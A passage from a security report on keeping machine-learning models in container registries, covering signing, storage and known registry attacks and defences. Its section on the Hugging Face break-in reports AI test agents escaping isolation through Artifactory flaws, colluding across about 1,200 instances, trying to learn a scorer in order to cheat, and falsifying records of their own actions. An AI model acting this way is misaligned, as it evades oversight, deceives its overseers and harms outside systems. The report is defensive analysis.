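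Existing tools can sign OCI artefacts, but a company still has to decide who signs and how servers verify the signatures. As of March 2026, *Implement Model Signing and Security Process*, an item in Red Hat's public work tracker, still listed the signing technology and the required level of trust as open questions for the models Red Hat packages and redistributes on Quay. Red Hat may have settled these questions without updating the item.

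### Size and pull times

Many container registries were set up for files much smaller than a large model. Iron Bank limits images to 20 gigabytes, which is enough for the weights of a model with about 10 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or about 40 billion at 4 bits. A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits needs 140 gigabytes, seven times the limit. Iron Bank also rejects images that only serve to move files, so an image containing only a model would probably not qualify at any size.

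A team can build a model into the same image as the program that runs it, but this tends to be slow. In the forum thread *Federation layer, Self-hosting of LLMs & Routing*, a user of Palantir's data platform describes doing this with a 4-billion-parameter model. The platform kept no local copy between runs, so each start took about five to ten minutes to reload everything. The user wanted to store the weights separately, which would make the image smaller and might let the team change models without replacing the program.

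Separate storage is also better for security updates. Suppose a company rebuilds its serving image every night to pick up fixes, and each build packs 140 gigabytes of weights into a new archive. The layer's digest may change even though the weights have not, and servers would then download all 140 gigabytes again, which took 37 minutes in the measurement by Kliukovkin cited earlier. If the weights are stored in their own artefact, the company can replace the program every night without changing the approved model.

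### One registry or two

Companies would keep models in their container registry mainly because they already have one. Their servers can already fetch from it, and their staff know how to back it up, control access and read its logs. The admission check can use the same keys for images and models, with a separate policy for each. If a model has to be recalled, staff can search one place for the model and any images that contain it. Microsoft says that enterprises are converging on a central registry for images and other artefacts, shared by many teams, with permissions set for each repository. Microsoft sells such a registry, but the approach is plausible for any company that does not want to run two systems.

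Some organisations may not be allowed to store models in a container registry. US defence rules reproduced in ATO Pathways' *Palo Alto Networks Prisma Cloud Compute Security Technical Implementation Guide* require container registries to hold only images that will be run as containers. Storing a model as a plain artefact appears to break this rule. A ModelCar image might be acceptable, because KServe runs it as a container, but the organisation would have to ask whoever assesses its systems.

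A separate registry can also prevent conflicts between rules for images and rules for models, such as those for automatic deletion. Companies that rebuild images every night have to delete old ones, and Microsoft's documentation includes a script that removes every version without a tag. Azure's sample settings for quarantine mode also switch on a 30-day retention policy, which applies to untagged versions. A company that deploys its models by digest may never have tagged them, so the clean-up could delete a model that is still in production. Nobody would notice until a server restarted and tried to fetch it.

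Large model downloads could also delay other downloads from a shared registry. If 20 servers start at once and each fetches a 140-gigabyte model, the registry has to send 2.8 terabytes. An urgent security fix for an unrelated application might have to wait behind that traffic. A local cache or a separate storage system behind the same registry would reduce the load.

For most companies, one registry with separate areas for container images and models is probably the better choice. The model area needs its own scanners, approvers and retention rules, and every approved version should have a fixed tag so that clean-up scripts don't delete it. The company can keep test results and approval records in MLflow or a similar tool, which is better suited to them than a container registry, and link them to the model by its digest. If the models begin to slow down the rest of the registry, the company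 can later move them to a separate one without changing their digests.

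## Attacks on the registry itself

A company that sends every external model through one registry gives attackers a single target. An attacker who takes over a developer's laptop can poison that developer's project, but one who takes over the registry can replace a model that 30 applications use, and the replacement reaches all of them under a trusted internal name. Developers who would have hesitated over a file from an unknown account may also load the same file without hesitation once it has the "approved" tag. Forkast (2026) raises this objection about JFrog's Artifactory, arguing that the integrity of everything a company builds depends on the security of that one installation.

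A registry is unusually exposed for a valuable system because it has to accept files from strangers, open them for scanning, and write to storage that production servers read.

### Hijacked uploads to Vertex AI

Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, published in June 2026, describes how an attacker could have replaced a model on its way into Google's registry. The flaw was in the software library that customers use to upload models to Vertex AI. The library first put the files in temporary storage for Google's service to collect. If the customer had not chosen a storage location, the library used one with a predictable name and did not check who owned it. An attacker could claim the name in advance, receive the upload and swap the model in the roughly 2.5 seconds before Google's service read it. The attacker's code would then run when the customer deployed the model.

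The attacker needed the customer's project ID, which is often public, but no access to the customer's account. The attack worked only if the customer relied on the default location and that location did not yet exist in the region. Unit 42 found the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the library. In the test, the code stole an access token that let the researchers read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project. They could also list the customer's database tables, though the published account does not describe reading the data in them.

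Unit 42 reported the problem on 5 March 2026. Google made the storage name unpredictable on 31 March and added an ownership check on 15 April, in version 1.148.0. Unit 42 saw no sign that criminals had used the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026). VPNCentral's *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Could Let Attackers Hijack Machine Learning Model* notes that Google had already dealt with a separate flaw in Vertex AI Experiments that also came from predictable storage names.

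The attacker changed the model before it reached the registry, so they didn't have to break into the registry itself. A company that signed its model after the upload would have signed the attacker's file. If it had signed the model before the upload and its server had verified the signature before loading, the server would have refused the substitute. The safetensors format would have kept the attacker from running code this way, but not from substituting other weights.

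### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents ran without their usual safeguards in an isolated environment, where a self-hosted copy of Artifactory supplied software packages. According to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face.

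METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, mainly through the shared Artifactory server. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat.

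Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR's account of the motive is probably more reliable, because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning.

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents got in by making the software that processes the hub's datasets run their code. The machine running that code also held secrets and access tokens, and from there the agents moved into other internal systems.

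Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are hosted applications). Hugging Face also checked its container images and software packages and found them clean. By 27 July it had established that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test. Hugging Face later corrected some details, including how long the attack lasted, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

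This is reassuring about the models people downloaded that month, but it does not show that the agents could not have altered a model if they had tried. They had deep access to internal systems, and SecureLayer7, a security company, reports that they stole a signing key, apparently one for access tokens. An attacker with the same access who wanted to poison models might have done much more damage to the hub.

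### Serious flaws in registry software

The software that companies use for their own registries has also had serious flaws, and the table shows some disclosed in 2026. The MLflow entries come from OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-2614*, which are records in public databases of software flaws. The Artifactory entries come from JFrog's security advisories, except for the 9.8 score, which comes from MITRE's *CVE-2026-82329*.

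| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Severity | Versions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow, CVE-2026-2651 | Overwrite other users' model files, with an ordinary account | Critical (9.0) | Up to 3.10.1 |
| MLflow, CVE-2026-2614 | Read files on the server without logging in | High (7.5) | Before 3.10.0 |
| Artifactory, CVE-2026-82329 | Become an administrator without logging in | Critical (9.8) | 7.161.0 to 7.161.19, and parts of five older release lines |
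| Artifactory, CVE-2026-69105 | Get untrusted packages into the cache without logging in | High | 7.161.0 to 7.161.16 |
| Artifactory, CVE-2026-65616 | Obtain an administrator's token, with an ordinary account | High | Before 7.146.27 |
| Artifactory, CVE-2026-68754 | Change protected content, with permission to publish but not delete | Medium | Before 7.146.35, and 7.161.0 to 7.161.16 |

CVE-2026-2651, a flaw in MLflow, is close to the worst case for a model registry, although it affects only servers that handle model files themselves. The flaw's description gives 3.10.0 as the fixed version, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) lists 3.11.0-rc.1. MLflow also shipped with a default administrator password, a flaw that TuxCare's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) rates 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

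Attackers have exploited some of these flaws quickly. CVE-2026-64849 let them make an MLflow server send requests to internal systems and return the responses. SecurityWeek reports that they began stealing cloud credentials this way within hours of the flaw being assigned a CVE number. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of exploited flaws on 19 August, and MLflow's developers fixed it in version 3.15.0, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) records that CISA added the critical Artifactory flaw to the list on 2 September and two more Artifactory flaws on 11 September.

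JFrog disclosed 43 flaws in Artifactory between 27 July and 28 August 2026, after only one in about the previous two years. The increase is probably due to more people looking for flaws, with help from AI, rather than the software suddenly getting worse. It-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* reports that at least three of the July entries credit OpenAI researchers, but neither JFrog nor OpenAI has confirmed whether these are the flaws the agents used.

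OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, which JFrog calls the new standard. But OpenAI has a large security team and was working directly with JFrog. A small company that runs its own registry may take weeks to patch it, which is too slow if attackers need only hours. JFrog patched its cloud service itself, so a hosted registry may be safer for a company that cannot update quickly. A company that runs its own registry should at least keep it off the public internet.

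### Protecting the weak points

The break-in at Hugging Face began on a machine that opened files from strangers, as a registry's scanner also does. It is safest to assume that a file will eventually take over the scanner. The company can scan each model on a new machine that has a read-only copy of the files, no passwords and no network access except to return its result, then delete the machine. A malicious file could still make the machine report that the file is clean. A second scanner, from a different developer and on a different machine, makes it harder for such a file to pass. The digest should come from the service that fetched the files, since a compromised scanner could also report a false one.

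OpenAI's agents got out through an internet-connected server that they could reach from inside. A caching proxy must be both reachable from inside and connected to the internet, but a private registry can split these roles between two services. One fetches models from the hub and can write only to quarantine. The other is the registry that staff and production servers use, and it has no internet access.

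**Accounts.** If one account can both upload and approve models, an attacker has to steal only one password. Different people should hold the two permissions, and no administrator should be able to override this rule alone. The separation fails if an attacker can impersonate other users, which two high-severity flaws in JFrog's August list allowed under certain conditions. Approvers can protect against this by signing each decision with a hardware key, which an impersonator would not have.

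Movable tags and overwritten files are easier to deal with. The company can lock its tags and keep approved models in write-once storage, which blocks changes for a fixed period. Because CVE-2026-68754 let publishers change protected content, the underlying storage system should also enforce this block, under an administrator account that the registry cannot use.

**Signing keys.** The signing key should be kept outside the registry, but this helps little if a separate signing service signs whatever the registry sends. An attacker could mark a malicious model as approved and wait for the signature. CVE-2026-68755, another JFrog flaw, let someone create misleading information about a release's promotion, the kind of record a signing service might rely on. The service should instead verify the approver's own signature and compute the digest from the files.

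A log of every signature helps to catch misuse of the signing key. If the log shows 12 signed models this week but the approvers remember only 11, somebody should investigate. A thief with a copy of the key could sign models elsewhere without adding to the log, so servers should also require proof that each signature is in the log. An internal log is enough, provided the registry's administrators cannot edit it. METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified parts.

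Relying on one hub carries a different risk, because the registry can store an exact copy of a model that somebody altered before the company downloaded it. If the developer publishes digests or signatures on its own website, reviewers can compare them with the hub's copy. After the July break-in, a company could also use its download records to list every model it had fetched between 9 and 13 July, download the same versions again and compare the digests. A difference would need explaining, but a match would not rule out an alteration that was still on the hub.

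Hugging Face also learned that it needed a suitable model ready before an incident. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A company could approve such a model in advance and keep a copy outside the registry, in case the registry itself is attacked.

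### Verification that does not trust the registry

Servers can protect themselves even if an attacker controls the registry completely, as long as the attacker does not have the signing key. Each server gets the public key from somewhere other than the registry and verifies every model before loading it, so it loads only models that the organisation has signed.

Because the attacker cannot sign anything new, the server will accept only approved models. The attacker can only withhold a model, supply an older approved version or substitute another approved model.

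The name check and approval expiry described earlier both make A smaller. If the deployment settings specify one exact version by its digest, A has a single member and the attacker can only withhold it. Withholding it can still cause an outage, so important services should keep a local copy of the model.

This protection works only if the server gets the checking program, the public key, the deployment settings and the list of withdrawn models from outside the registry. If the server relies on the registry to check signatures, an attacker who controls the registry can report a bad signature as valid.

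| What the attacker controls | What a server that verifies independently may load |
|---|---|
| The registry and its storage | Only models with a current approval, or only one exact version if the settings name its digest |
| An uploader's account | The same, unless reviewers approve the attacker's upload |
| The scanner | A harmful model, if a false result leads reviewers to approve it |
| The signing key and the registry | Any model the attacker signs, unless the settings name a digest or the server requires a log entry |
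| The signing service, the registry and the deployment settings | Any model |

### One target or many downloads

A company without a private registry still has a single point of attack. If every team downloads from Hugging Face, an attacker who controls the hub can reach all of them, and the company has no say in how the hub is defended. A private registry adds a second point of attack, but it also prevents changes on the hub from reaching models that the company has already copied and approved.

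The invented company from the start of the report can show how large the new risk would have to be. Its registry prevented about 7.2 harmful deployments a year, before subtracting those that result from attacks on the registry. Let q be the chance each year that somebody takes it over, and n the number of deployments they then poison. The registry still reduces the number of harmful deployments if

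q × n < 7.2.

If a takeover would poison 40 deployments, q has to stay below 18%. A coordinated attack on 40 applications may do more damage than 40 unrelated bad downloads. If each poisoned deployment counts three times as much, the limit falls to 6%, which a neglected server open to the internet could plausibly exceed. If independent verification then stopped nine in ten of the poisoned deployments, the limit would rise to 60%. For a company with limited time, getting servers to check digests is probably more useful than adding another layer of protection around the registry.

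Whether approval makes people careless is harder to assess. Nguyen and colleagues found little sign that open-source developers check models before loading them, so many teams may not be careful to begin with. A more likely problem is that a team gives an approved model access to passwords or production systems because it assumes someone has verified that the model is safe. The limits on what each model may do should stay in place after approval.

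There seem to be no published figures on how often attackers break into private model registries or how many companies verify models independently. There also seems to be no public case of an attacker replacing an approved model in a company's registry. Attackers have exploited MLflow and Artifactory, but the clearest reports concern stolen credentials. Attackers may rarely replace models because credentials are easier to turn into money. Replacements may also go unnoticed, since a company that never compares digests is unlikely to discover them.
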